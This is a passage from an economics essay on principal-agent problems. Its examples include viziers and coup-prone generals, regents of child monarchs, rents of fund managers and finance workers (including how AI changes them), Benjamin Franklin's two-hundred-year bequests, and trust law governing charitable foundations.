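This ruler does best with a vizier who is right about 80% of the time. A complete fool misses too many plots, and an excellent judge costs too much. If the throne were worth 2,000, the ruler would want the best vizier available. If plotters could offer 200 instead of 100, perhaps because the regime looked weak, the ruler would do best with a vizier who is right only about 60% of the time. Egorov and Sonin likewise concluded that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to trade competence for loyalty.

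Harsh punishment makes mediocre viziers attractive to the ruler. If a vizier who joins a failed plot loses only his job and salary, even the guesser needs 30 to stay loyal. The total cost to the ruler then falls steadily from 180 with a guesser to 100 with a perfect judge, so the ruler should hire the best judge. Egorov and Sonin offered this as one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government.

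In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their model a "toy model", useful for seeing roughly how things work but poor at precise forecasts. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) gives a different reason for a dictator to prefer less able subordinates. In its model, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice affects the dictator's chance of survival. Able people have less to fear from a change of ruler, because the next one will probably want to hire them too.

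### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They usually conclude that a dangerous enemy abroad makes a coup more likely, because it forces the ruler to build a bigger army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this overlooks what happens after the coup, when the general who takes over has to face the same enemy.

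In their model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how much to spend on the army. The general chooses between loyalty and a coup, and whoever is then in charge of the army faces the external threat. Suppose that ruling is worth 100 to the general and his present position is worth 50. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 20 whether or not it succeeds. His army is four times as strong as the palace guard, which in the model gives a coup an 80% chance of success. If the enemy then wins, he loses everything.

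| Strength of the threat (palace guard = 1) | Chance that the army defeats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 20 |

The general rebels when the threat is small and stays loyal when it is large. A strong enemy reduces the value of both options in the same proportion, but the coup still costs 20. In general, he stays loyal if

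T ≥ (θm/c)[θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)],

where T is the strength of the threat, θ is the general's competence, m is the army's resources, and b and c are the value of his present position and the cost of a coup, as shares of the value of ruling. With the figures above, the right-hand side is 2. The cost of the coup is essential to this result. If it were zero, the general in the table would rebel against any threat at all, so a foreign enemy protects only a ruler who has already made coups costly.

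In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by choosing a general from a group that does well under the regime and, if necessary, keeping the army weaker than the threat warrants. Coups occur when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, which is another case of hidden information. Suppose the ruler fears a threat of 4 and builds the army in the table. If the general learns that the threat is actually 1, he rebels. The ruler could keep him loyal whether the threat was 4 or 1 by cutting the army's strength from 4 to 3.2, but the army's chance of defeating a threat of 4 would fall from 50% to about 45%.

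McMahon and Slantchev also argue that a ruler should hire the best general available and limit his budget, rather than choose a mediocre one. Competence and resources enter their model only as the product θm, so a general who is twice as competent as another and has half the money is equally useful and equally dangerous, but costs the ruler half as much. They add that Egorov and Sonin treat competence as unrelated to the ability to beat the enemy, and that saving on a vizier's pay looks much less attractive if a poor vizier makes defeat more likely. However, the two models concern different skills. Cutting the budget makes a brilliant commander less dangerous, but not a minister whose advantage is knowing which plots will succeed.

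Some evidence supports McMahon and Slantchev's main argument. In an erratum to the article, they cite two studies. One found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and the other found that they are less likely even in a crisis. The timing of two mamluk coups also fits their argument. The mamluks killed Turanshah less than a month after capturing Louis IX. In 1260 the sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut in Palestine, and a group of officers led by Baybars murdered him on the way home.

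Qutuz's own rise does not fit McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which the general leads the same army against the enemy whether or not he rebels, so a coup never improves the defence. When the ruler is a child, a general can argue that a coup would improve it. In 1259, with the Mongols advancing on Syria, Qutuz deposed Aybak's young son al-Mansur Ali, for whom he had been governing, on the grounds that the country needed a grown man who could fight.

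### Child monarchs and their regents

A child on the throne is less able than the adults who govern in his name, and the economist Robin Hanson has used the child monarch as an example of a principal less able than his agents. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium who succeeded before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500, and says their accession did not inevitably bring instability. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), by contrast, describes instability as the almost invariable result.

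A king who named no heir gave his supporters little reason to stay loyal as he aged, since nobody could promise to reward them after his death, but naming an ambitious adult gave that person a reason to remove him. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested the theory that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because the heir is known in advance and is young enough to wait. In data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, the risk of deposition was substantially lower under primogeniture than under election or succession by brothers.

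There seems to be no general count of how often regents took the throne. England offers a small sample, in which six of the 14 kings between 1216 and 1547 came to the throne as minors, according to Unofficial Royalty's *Protectors and Regents of England*.

| King and age at accession | Who governed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Henry III, 9 | William Marshal, then other ministers | Took over the government in 1227 |
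| Edward III, 14 | His mother Isabella and Roger Mortimer | Seized power from them in 1330 |
| Richard II, 10 | Councils of nobles and officials | Took over during the 1380s |
| Henry VI, under 1 | A council, with his uncles as protectors | Took over in 1437 |
| Edward V, 12 | His uncle Richard, duke of Gloucester | Richard took the throne in 1483 |
| Edward VI, 9 | The duke of Somerset, then the duke of Northumberland | Died at 15, before he could take over |

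In one of the six reigns, the protector took the crown. Of the other five kings, three took power without having to fight a regent, one had to use force, and one died before he was old enough to rule. In Scotland, all seven monarchs who succeeded between 1406 and 1567 were minors, and none of their regents took the throne.

In Cairo, by contrast, four boys held the title of sultan between 1250 and 1300 while officers governed for them, and each boy lost the title to his officer. Aybak removed al-Ashraf Musa, Qutuz removed al-Mansur Ali, Qalawun removed the seven-year-old Salamish, and Kitbugha removed al-Nasir Muhammad. Johnston's *Game of Mamluk Thrones, 1290-1330* recounts that Kitbugha soon lost the throne to his own deputy, Lajin. After Lajin's murder, the officers could not agree on a leader and brought al-Nasir back at 14.

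These numbers are small, come from only three countries, and cover only who held the throne. A regent can let a child keep the title while holding the real power. *Child Emperor vs Empress Dowager* (2020) describes how three child rulers in a row inherited the state of Western Xia, in north-western China, between 1048 and 1099, amid coups and poison plots. The second, Huizong, tried to govern for himself, and his mother had him confined. Historians have often described the sultans in Cairo after 1341 as similar figureheads. One of them, Kujuk, was so young that his tutor guided his hand when he signed state papers. But Van Steenbergen (2007), in *Is anyone my guardian . . . ?*, argues that most of these sultans were not the weak minors historians had taken them for.

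English and Scottish regents faced more obstacles to taking the throne than mamluk officers did, though they were not obviously more honest. Most of the nobility had inherited their land, so they had an interest in upholding the rule that a son succeeds his father, even when the son is a child. Mamluk officers had no comparable interest, since their own sons could not normally succeed them. Richard of Gloucester had to have his nephews declared illegitimate before he could claim the crown. In 1553 Northumberland tried to keep power by putting his daughter-in-law, Lady Jane Grey, on the throne. The nobility would not support her, her reign lasted about ten days, and Northumberland was executed.

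The choice of regent also mattered. William Marshal was about 70 and had no claim to the throne, and he needed the barons' help to defeat a French prince who did claim it. He secured that help partly by reissuing Magna Carta, which limited the power of the king he was protecting. In 1422 the lords refused to make Henry VI's uncle Humphrey regent and gave him the lesser title of protector, under a council. France often entrusted the government to the king's mother, who could not inherit the crown. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives reduced a ruler's risk of being deposed in 27 European monarchies. Female relatives reduced the risk from both family members and outsiders, while male relatives mainly reduced the risk from outsiders.

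A regent also had to expect the child to grow up. Edward III was 17 when he had Mortimer arrested and hanged. A regent therefore had reason to govern in a way the adult king would forgive, or to remove the child before he came of age. Edward V and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London within months of their uncle's accession.

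## Fund managers whose work clients cannot check

A fund manager cannot use force against clients, and dissatisfied clients can take their money elsewhere. But clients struggle to tell whether a manager is doing good work, because a careless manager can also have a good year. Managers also choose their specialism before any client meets them, whereas the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model chooses how competent a vizier to hire.

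Biais and Landier (2020), in *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents*, conclude that each generation of managers chooses more complex work than the last and earns larger rents from it, until clients gain nothing by hiring a manager.

### The rent from complex work

In the model, a manager's career lasts two periods. At the start, each manager picks a skill b between 0 and 1 and keeps it for life. A higher b means a more complex task, with more parts to check. If the manager does the work, each unit of the client's money produces R(b) per period. R(b) rises with b, but at a decreasing rate. Clients who invest for themselves get 1 per period.

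If the manager shirks, the money produces nothing with probability Δ and R(b) otherwise. Shirking costs the client ΔR(b) on average and is worth bΔR(b) to the manager. Biais and Landier assume that this benefit rises with complexity, because a manager with more to check saves more effort by not checking. The manager has no savings to pay a fine with.

Let w₂ be the wage for success in the second period. The manager works in that period if

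w₂ ≥ (1 − Δ)w₂ + bΔR(b), which simplifies to w₂ ≥ bR(b).

In the first period the manager also has the second wage to lose, because the client fires anyone who fails. If 1 unit next period is worth δ to the manager today, the condition is

w₁ + δw₂ ≥ (1 − Δ)(w₁ + δw₂) + bΔR(b), which simplifies to w₁ + δw₂ ≥ bR(b).

The lowest wages that meet both conditions are w₂ = bR(b) and w₁ = (1 − δ)bR(b). Their combined present value at the start of the career is bR(b). All of it is agency rent, because managers in the model have no other offer and would accept the job for nothing. The wages do not depend on Δ, because a lower chance of failure reduces the penalty for shirking and the gain from shirking in the same proportion.

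The second wage deters shirking in both periods, so deferring pay saves the client money. An old manager has no later period, so a client who hires one must pay the full bR(b) for a single period's work. If the client values next period's money at β, two old managers in succession cost (1 + β)bR(b), while one young manager who stays for both periods costs (1 + β − δ)bR(b). With β and δ both at 0.9, the old managers cost 1.9 times as much as the young one.

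A client who hires a young manager therefore nets R(b)[(1 + β) − (1 + β − δ)b] over the two periods, which is R(b)(1.9 − b) with these discount factors. Suppose R(b) = 1 + 2b − b².

| Complexity b | Output per period | Manager's rent | Client's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.64 | 0.66 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.57 | 2.16 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

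Clients do best when b is about 0.43. As b rises further, output keeps rising, but the rent rises faster. At b = 1 the manager produces twice what the client could produce alone, but the client gets only 1.80, less than the 1.90 from investing alone. No client would accept that, so managers cannot take b beyond about 0.95, where clients do equally well with or without a manager.

### Why competition does not hold complexity down

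Competition does not keep managers at the 0.43 that clients prefer, even though the model has at least as many managers as jobs. A client sees a manager's b only after meeting them, and looking for another manager has a cost, however small. If every manager chose 0.43, a client who met one with a slightly higher b would still hire them, because the difference would be smaller than the cost of looking again. Every manager can work out that a slightly higher b would not lose them the client, so 0.43 does not last. Peter Diamond described a similar effect of search costs in 1971. If searching were free, clients could interview every manager, and 0.43 would be one possible outcome.

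The older generation still provides some competition. A client can turn down a young manager, hire an old one with simpler skills, and hire another old one next period. The replacement in the second period costs as much as the young manager would have cost by then, so the comparison comes down to the first period. When search costs are close to zero, the young manager can raise b until

R(b)[1 − (1 − δ)b] = R(a)(1 − a),

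where a is the older generation's choice. The left side is what the client keeps in the first period after paying the young manager's small first wage, and the right side is what the client keeps after paying an old manager in full. If δ were zero, young managers would have no advantage and would choose the same complexity as their elders. Since δ is positive, they are cheaper to motivate, and they use up the difference by choosing more complex work.

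With δ at 0.9, young managers are so much cheaper that the older generation hardly restrains them, and the next generation goes straight from 0.43 to 0.95. A gradual climb requires managers who care little about later pay, which is not so odd when a period is half a career. If δ is 0.1 and β stays at 0.9, clients prefer 0.20, and the next two generations choose 0.34 and then 0.42, which is almost exactly the new limit. High turnover also slows the climb, because a wage promised for the second period does little to motivate someone who will probably have left by then.

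Deferring pay saves money for any client who does it, but managers eventually take the whole saving by choosing more complex work, so clients end up with 1.90 whether δ is 0.9 or 0.1.

Biais and Landier conclude that managers choose more complexity than is best for clients or for society. The rent only moves money from clients to managers, so the social loss must come from the cost of acquiring the skills. Suppose two people train for every job, and each spends 0.5b on training. Total output minus training costs is then highest when b is about 0.74, which is more than clients want and less than managers choose. If training were nearly free, the managers' choice of 0.95 would be too high only for the clients.

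### Index funds as a limit on rents

The limit depends on what clients can get without a manager. Suppose an index fund, which cheaply holds all the stocks in a market, pays them 1.2 per period instead of 1. They will then hire a manager only if they net at least 2.28. Managers therefore cannot go beyond 0.71, and the rent falls from 1.90 to 1.36. If the index fund paid 1.3, no manager could match it, so clients would hire none.

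Biais and Landier argue that when safe assets and index funds pay little, managers can take on more complexity and collect larger rents. But a rising stock market may not restrain managers much, because it raises their returns too. To restrain them, the index fund has to do well compared with them. Even then, clients who hire a manager get only what the index fund would have paid them, and the manager keeps the rest.

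### What happened to pay in finance

Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, traced American finance pay from 1909 to 2006. Until 1933 finance workers earned on average over 50% more than other private-sector workers. The gap narrowed after the regulations of the 1930s, had almost closed by 1980, and then widened again. By 2006 finance workers earned about 50% more than others with the same education, and top executives in finance earned about 250% more than executives elsewhere. An index of how complex finance jobs were relative to other jobs followed the same pattern.

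Rents that grow with complexity would produce this pattern, but so would deregulation alone. In Philippon and Reshef's regressions, deregulation accounts for about 80% of the variation over time in relative pay in finance. They argue that strict rules had reduced the work available to skilled people in finance, and that these people returned when the rules were lifted. Computers explain less, since the finance industry looked much the same in the 1920s, before computers, as it did in the 1990s.

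The timing might help to separate the two explanations. In Biais and Landier's model, a rule change raises the limit on complexity at once, but each generation's choices still limit the next generation's, so pay can keep rising long afterwards. American deregulation began around 1980, and pay exceeded what education could explain only after 1990. But the Glass–Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking and seems to have mattered most, was loosened from 1987 and repealed only in 1999, so the delay may just reflect how long deregulation took.

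Some of the premium is not rent. Philippon and Reshef estimated that greater earnings risk explains about half of the rise in the average premium, and changes in firm size about a fifth of the premium for executives. They also found that pay had shifted towards later in a career. By 2000, starting pay was 9% higher in finance than elsewhere, and pay then rose about two percentage points a year faster. Pay would follow this pattern if employers deferred it to discourage shirking.

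The main rival explanation is skill combined with scale. If the best traders now handle much larger sums, a small difference in ability is worth a lot of money, and firms will bid for it. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, Célérier and Vallée (2019) studied graduates of French engineering schools and measured their talent by how hard their school was to get into. Talent raised pay more in finance than in other industries, and the difference had grown since the 1980s. In a 2015 draft, they found that the return to talent was three times as high in finance as elsewhere, and that this explained almost all of the finance wage premium.

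By contrast, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that talent and education together explain at most 20% of the rise in Swedish finance workers' relative pay. They used records of the whole Swedish workforce from 1990 to 2017, including the tests of reasoning and character that young men took for military service. Average pay in finance rose from 120% of pay in the rest of the private sector in 1990 to about 170% in 2014. Finance workers were more talented than average throughout, but their talent did not increase, even among the highest earners. The growing profits that financial firms shared with their employees explain up to half of the rise in relative pay.

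The French and Swedish results are hard to reconcile completely. Part of the difference may be that the French study compares graduates of elite schools with each other, while the Swedish one covers everybody. In Sweden, relative pay rose at all levels of talent, and even for secretaries and doorkeepers.

The rise in doorkeepers' pay is also hard to explain with Biais and Landier's theory, because guarding the entrance to a bank has presumably not become much more complex. Their theory could still be right about traders if something else raised the pay of other staff. Böhm and colleagues list moral hazard, ideas of fairness and poor corporate governance as possible reasons for firms to share their profits.

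In a 2018 draft, Biais and Landier compare 180 American industries between 2010 and 2016. They measure complexity by the number of functions each executive holds and by how often the word "complex" or its variants appear in companies' annual reports. Pay grew by about 12 percentage points more where complexity grew by one standard deviation more, and by 8 percentage points less where turnover was one standard deviation higher. Both results agree with the model, but Biais and Landier call them descriptive and do not claim that complexity caused the increases. The two measures of complexity are barely related, with a correlation of 0.12, and an executive who takes on more functions may just be doing more work. The data also cover only six years, which is a short time for testing a theory about generations.

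According to *Careers in Finance* (2026), asset management and investment banking still pay a large risk-adjusted premium over a whole career, but the premium has shrunk from one cohort to the next, especially compared with high tech. This newer evidence does not show rents rising indefinitely. In Biais and Landier's model, rents level off once they reach the limit, and would fall only if something lowered the limit, as better index funds might.

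Hedge funds, by contrast, have taken a growing share of their gains as fees. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Kept $1.8 Trillion as Fees, or Half Their Gains* (2025) cites estimates by LCH Investments, a firm that invests in hedge funds, that fees took roughly 30% of gains until the early 2000s and have more recently taken about 50%. This could be due to how funds charge rather than to complexity, since they take a performance fee on gains and do not refund it after losses. In the sample studied in NBER's *The Bottom Line on Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, the average performance fee was 19%, but managers collected 49.6% of the funds' combined profits above the agreed threshold. The best managers kept a smaller share, which Reuters' *Hedge funds have charged almost 2trln in fees since 1969 says LCH* puts at 34.3% for the top 20 funds.

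### When AI does part of the work

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) study how these rents change as AI improves. In their model, a financial firm divides a project's tasks between a worker, whose effort it cannot see, and a machine that costs nothing to use. The firm pays the worker only if the whole project succeeds.

Suppose the firm invests 100 in a project that returns 200 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The machine does half the tasks and adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success. The worker does the other half and adds 30 points, at an effort cost of 6. The bonus for success has to be 20, so that the worker's effort raises expected pay by enough to cover that cost (0.3 × 20 = 6). The project succeeds 70% of the time, so the worker's expected pay is 14, which leaves a rent of 8 after subtracting the effort cost.

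Suppose the machine gets better at its half and contributes 45 points. The worker does the same tasks with the same effort for the same bonus, but collects the bonus 75% of the time, and the rent rises to 9. Colliard and Zhao call this the free-riding effect. It arises because the firm pays for success, and a better machine makes success more likely even if the worker shirks. The effect is weaker but still present when each task needs both the worker and the machine.

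The worker loses the rent if the firm drops them, which can happen while the worker is still better at those tasks. With the worker, the firm's investors receive 0.75 × (200 − 20) = 135 on average. If the machine could contribute 23 points on the worker's half, compared with the worker's 30, the project would succeed 68% of the time and investors would receive 136 on average, so the firm would drop the worker. Investors would gain 1 and the worker would lose 9, a combined loss of 8.

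AI also moves money between firms when they compete for a fixed amount of capital. If it improves at tasks that every firm has already automated, such as standard data analysis, capital moves to the firms with the most productive workers, who need smaller rents. If it improves at tasks that only some firms have automated, capital moves to those firms, which employ fewer people per dollar invested and pay them larger rents. Colliard and Zhao think general-purpose AI will probably have the second effect, so they predict fewer finance jobs, each with a larger rent.

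Workers who can secretly pass their tasks to an AI system earn even more, because the firm has to pay them enough that they choose to do the work themselves. A better AI system also puts downward pressure on their pay, because the firm has less reason to object when workers use it and so can pay them less to refrain.

Evidence from stock analysts fits Colliard and Zhao's model better on job losses than on which workers leave. In *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, Grennan found that analysts were more likely to leave the profession if they covered stocks for which AI was more powerful. Highly accurate analysts were especially likely to leave, and they moved to jobs outside research. In the model, firms drop their less productive workers first. The difference may be because the most accurate analysts had better jobs to go to, an option that workers in the model lack.

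## Benjamin Franklin's two-hundred-year bequests

Benjamin Franklin, who died in April 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he had built his printing business, with a plan for managing the money until about 1990. Unlike an unhappy client of a fund manager, he would not be able to withdraw the money if it was managed badly.

Franklin got the idea for his bequests from a satire. According to the newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993), the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour mocked American optimism in 1785 with a story about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote back to thank him for the idea.

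Loans from two friends had set Franklin up in business, and he wanted to do the same for other young men. *Franklin's Will* required each city to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there. A borrower could take between £15 and £60 if two respectable citizens guaranteed the debt. He had to repay a tenth of it each year, and the managers would lend those repayments to others. Franklin calculated that each £1,000 would become £131,000 in 100 years. The managers were to spend £100,000 of that on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. By the end of that century, the £31,000 would have grown to £4,061,000, of which £1,061,000 would go to the city and £3 million to the state. He did not say how they should use it, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

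At 5% compound interest, £1 becomes about £131 in a century, and Franklin multiplied by 131 once for each century. His totals are right if every pound is always on loan, every borrower pays and nobody charges for running the scheme. The table converts them at about $4.44 to the pound, the rate at which his executors paid Boston.

| | Franklin's projection | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
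| Fund at the end of the first term | $582,000 | $391,000 (1891) | $172,000 (1907) |
| Paid out from it | $444,000 | $329,000 | $133,000 |
| Fund at the end of the second term | $18 million | $4.65 million | $2.26 million |

The Boston figures come from the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' 1960 and 1993 judgments, both titled *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*. The first Philadelphia payout comes from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, and the final Philadelphia total comes from DeLeon.

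### Bad debts and slow growth

Philadelphia lent the money and often failed to collect it. A committee of its council reported in 1837 that the fund was lent out to 112 borrowers. Nineteen had paid neither principal nor interest, in some cases for 34 years, and another 90 were behind. The city had waited so long that it might no longer be able to enforce 58 of the debts. If every borrower had paid up, which the committee thought hopeless, the fund would have held $23,627, compared with the $39,833 it would have reached with steady compound interest.

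Franklin assumed there would always be "virtuous and benevolent citizens" willing to manage the loans without pay. He therefore relied almost entirely on one of the four remedies for a principal–agent problem, choosing good agents, and he left that choice to people he would never meet. An unpaid official had little reason to chase a neighbour for an old debt, and the young men who would have borrowed the money next did not know they had missed out on it. Officials also changed often. According to the Board of City Trusts, citizens who thought this turnover was harming Philadelphia's charitable funds secured a law in 1869 that created a separate board to run them.

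Boston was more careful, at least from about 1820. From 1827 its managers kept most of the money with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, which paid about 5⅓% a year in 1836. Over the first century the fund grew by about 4.6% a year, less than half a percentage point below Franklin's assumed rate, but this left it a third short of the total he had projected. In the second century it grew by about 4% a year, and it ended with roughly a quarter of what he had projected. The last few decades were the worst. Between 1959 and 1991 the fund did not quite triple, while American consumer prices more than quadrupled.

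Philadelphia finished with half as much as Boston mainly because it had failed to collect debts several generations earlier. The usual explanation is that Boston invested more wisely, and Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, quotes the historian Whitfield Bell to that effect. This fits the first century but not the second. Philadelphia had only about $39,000 left after its payout in 1907, but that grew by almost 5% a year, faster than Boston's money.

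### When young tradesmen stopped borrowing

Even a perfect manager would have run out of borrowers. Boston lent out nearly all of its fund in the first few years, but the number of qualified applicants then fell. Guarantors had to repay all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans it made between 1811 and 1836, so people became reluctant to guarantee new ones. By 1836 less than 6% of the fund was on loan to tradesmen. The fund's treasurer, William Minot, doubted that a young married craftsman gained anything by borrowing on Franklin's terms. Factories were also replacing the workshops in which apprentices had trained, and Boston made its last such loan in 1886.

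The managers then had to decide whether it mattered more to find new borrowers as close as possible to the ones Franklin had in mind or to protect the money for the citizens of 1991. Philadelphia favoured lending, and for the fund's last 50 years it lent mostly to people buying homes. Boston favoured investment, although in later years it lent to medical students. Bruce Yenawine, a historian who studied both funds for years, told DeLeon that Philadelphia's approach was closer to what Franklin wanted. In his dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), he nonetheless criticises both cities for failing to keep the money on loan to individuals.

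The disagreement reached the courts in 1959. A technical school in Boston wanted the fund at once, and its supporters argued that the trust had lost its purpose because nobody could make the loans any more. The Massachusetts court refused to end the trust. It held that Franklin had a second purpose, to make gifts to the city and the state after 100 and 200 years, and that this was still possible.

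### The choices Franklin left to others

Franklin suggested spending the first payout on public works such as bridges, baths and pavements, and proposed that Philadelphia pipe in water from Wissahickon Creek, but he left the decision to the managers. Boston built a technical school, and Philadelphia gave its money to the Franklin Institute, which opened a science museum in 1934. Neither is an obvious example of public works, but Franklin had given the managers discretion to make such choices. Leaving loans uncollected, by contrast, broke his instructions.

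Boston took 17 years to turn its payout into a school. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 and lost, but the lawsuit delayed the division of the fund. There was then a dispute over who the fund's managers were. Franklin had named the town's selectmen, who were its elected officers, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. But Boston had become a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, the city's aldermen claimed to be the selectmen's successors until a court ruled in 1903 that they were not. The court appointed new managers, Andrew Carnegie matched the money, and the school opened in 1908.

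State legislators twice tried to decide the second payout early. In 1958 the legislature voted to give the whole fund to the school if the court approved, but the court refused. In 1977 legislators proposed promising it to Boston University, and the court advised that this would be unconstitutional. It read the codicil as leaving the choice to the city and state governments of 1991. After the trust expired, the school argued that the 1958 law could now take effect, and lost in 1993. Its president told Nealon (1993) that the school had been counting on the money for 34 years. The school eventually got the money because the legislature passed a new law in its favour. The courts had protected later officials' right to choose, and those officials made the same choice as the 1958 legislature.

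In Philadelphia, the mayor's office first planned to spend the city's share on a concert featuring Aretha Franklin. After a public outcry, the mayor appointed a committee. It considered more than 270 proposals, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Franklin fund to go to city students* (1990), and chose vocational training for high school students. Pennsylvania's legislators put the state's share into community foundations, as York County Community Foundation's *Ben Franklin Trust Fund* describes. Franklin's wording by then allowed almost any public use, so public opinion did more than the text to keep Philadelphia's share close to his original aim.

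### Whose agent is a trustee?

Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, argues that a trust has two principal–agent problems, while a company has one main problem. The settlor, who creates the trust, relies on the trustee to follow the original instructions, and the beneficiaries rely on the same trustee to manage the property in their interest. Sitkoff calls the settlor's problem the temporal agency problem because it concerns whether the trustee will stay loyal to the settlor's wishes over time.

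When the two principals want different things, Sitkoff puts the settlor first. He thinks the law should protect beneficiaries from a careless or selfish trustee, but only as far as the settlor's instructions allow. Yet he points out that under traditional American law settlors cannot enforce the terms of the trust, even while alive, so they have to depend on others to go to court even though their wishes take priority.

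Sitkoff wrote about private trusts, such as those parents set up for their children, and left charities to later work. The temporal problem is probably worse for a charity. A child whose trustee wastes the money knows the loss is theirs and can sue. Franklin's future borrowers could not have proved that a loan was meant for them, so protecting them fell to public officials such as the state attorney general.

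Tritt (2011) argues in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law* that the agency model fits trusts badly. The model assumes that people are selfish and want to maximise wealth, but they often create trusts for reasons of faith, family or principle. Tritt imagines an environmentalist who tells her trustee to invest only in companies she approves of, knowing that her descendants may receive less. He fears that her wishes would be overridden under a theory based on wealth. He adds that the model leaves out trust and social norms, and so overstates how badly trustees behave. He also finds it unclear whether a trustee is the agent of the settlor, the beneficiaries or the trust itself.

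The environmentalist is a weak example against Sitkoff, because his rule already puts her instructions ahead of her descendants' wealth. Uncertainty about the principal is a better objection, and Boston's fund illustrates it. A manager who stopped making risky loans failed the young tradesmen of 1830 but benefited the citizens of 1991, and Franklin had told him to care about both. Even if later generations owe a dead founder obedience, loyalty to Franklin cannot settle what the manager should have done.

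### Cy-près and the Buck Trust

Under a doctrine called cy-près, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court may replace a charity's purpose with one close to it, normally only if it finds that the original has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court change how trustees run a charity without changing its purpose. Abbinante, in *Protecting "Donor Intent" in Charitable Foundations*, cites an Illinois case in which a donor had left money to a "Cancer Research Fund" that did not exist, and the court gave it to the American Cancer Society. A court in Georgia removed an illegal racial restriction from a scholarship fund.

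Those cases are easy, because nobody could lawfully have carried out the instructions as written. More often, trustees go to court because they think the instructions are wasteful. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left the San Francisco Foundation oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and the gift was soon worth more than $250 million. Marin was already one of the richest counties in the United States.

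In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money in the other counties around San Francisco Bay. It argued that Buck had not foreseen the size of her gift and would have wanted it to do more good. Officials and charities in Marin opposed the request, as did the state's attorney general. After a long trial in 1986, the judge ruled that cy-près did not apply because the money could still help people in Marin, even if it might do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation based in Marin took it over.

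The central issue in the dispute was Hart's question of who decides matters that a contract does not cover. Buck's will had no provision for the gift becoming 25 times as large. The foundation thought this left the decision to the trustee, while the judge thought Buck had already made it by specifying Marin. Buck's narrow wording also gave people in Marin a strong reason to supervise the trustee, because they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and they could afford lawyers. No group in Philadelphia in 1837 had a comparable stake in Franklin's loans.

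Abbinante argues that courts should generally hold trustees to the donor's wishes, because rich people will give less if they expect trustees to ignore their wishes. His main example is the Barnes Foundation near Philadelphia, whose founder, Albert Barnes, ordered that his paintings stay where they hung at his death and restricted public visits. By 1995 courts had allowed longer opening hours and an admission charge. In 2004, after Abbinante wrote, a judge let the foundation move the whole collection to the city centre. Under the rule in the Buck case, trustees can't change a founder's plan just because they have a better one. The rule also preserves founders' mistakes, and in that case it let a rich county keep money that poorer people a few miles away could have used.

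### Foundations that outlive their donors

Franklin set an end date for his bequests, but many American foundations are meant to last forever. Tax law encourages this by leaving most of their investment income untaxed. They have to distribute only about 5% of their investment assets each year.

In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, Galle compared foundations' tax returns before and after the death of their last living donor. After the death, administrative expenses relative to grants rose by about 12%. The share of assets that foundations paid out fell by about 7%, and within a few years it had dropped to the legal minimum. If these are proportional changes, a foundation that had spent 10 cents on administration for every dollar of grants would spend about 11, and one that had paid out 6% of its assets would pay out about 5.6%.

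Donors do not usually choose when to die, so Galle concludes that the deaths caused the changes. He interprets the changes as agency costs, with managers running the foundation for their own comfort and security once nobody is watching. But a donor's death may also mean that the foundation has to hire someone to do work the donor did without pay, or that a large bequest arrives faster than the staff can spend it. Lower spending is also not clearly disloyal if the donor wanted the foundation to last. Galle's data show that foundations change when their donors die, but they are weaker evidence about the managers' motives.

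The measured changes are also fairly small. They fit the view of Fama and Jensen, among others, that agency costs in non-profit organisations are low, partly because people who care about a cause accept lower pay to work for it. Galle replies that overhead and payout are only the easiest things to measure, and that choices about which causes to support may drift further than either. He also stresses that taxpayers today help to fund grants that a foundation may not make for decades. He estimates that tax benefits can amount to a matching grant of 70% or more of a gift's value.

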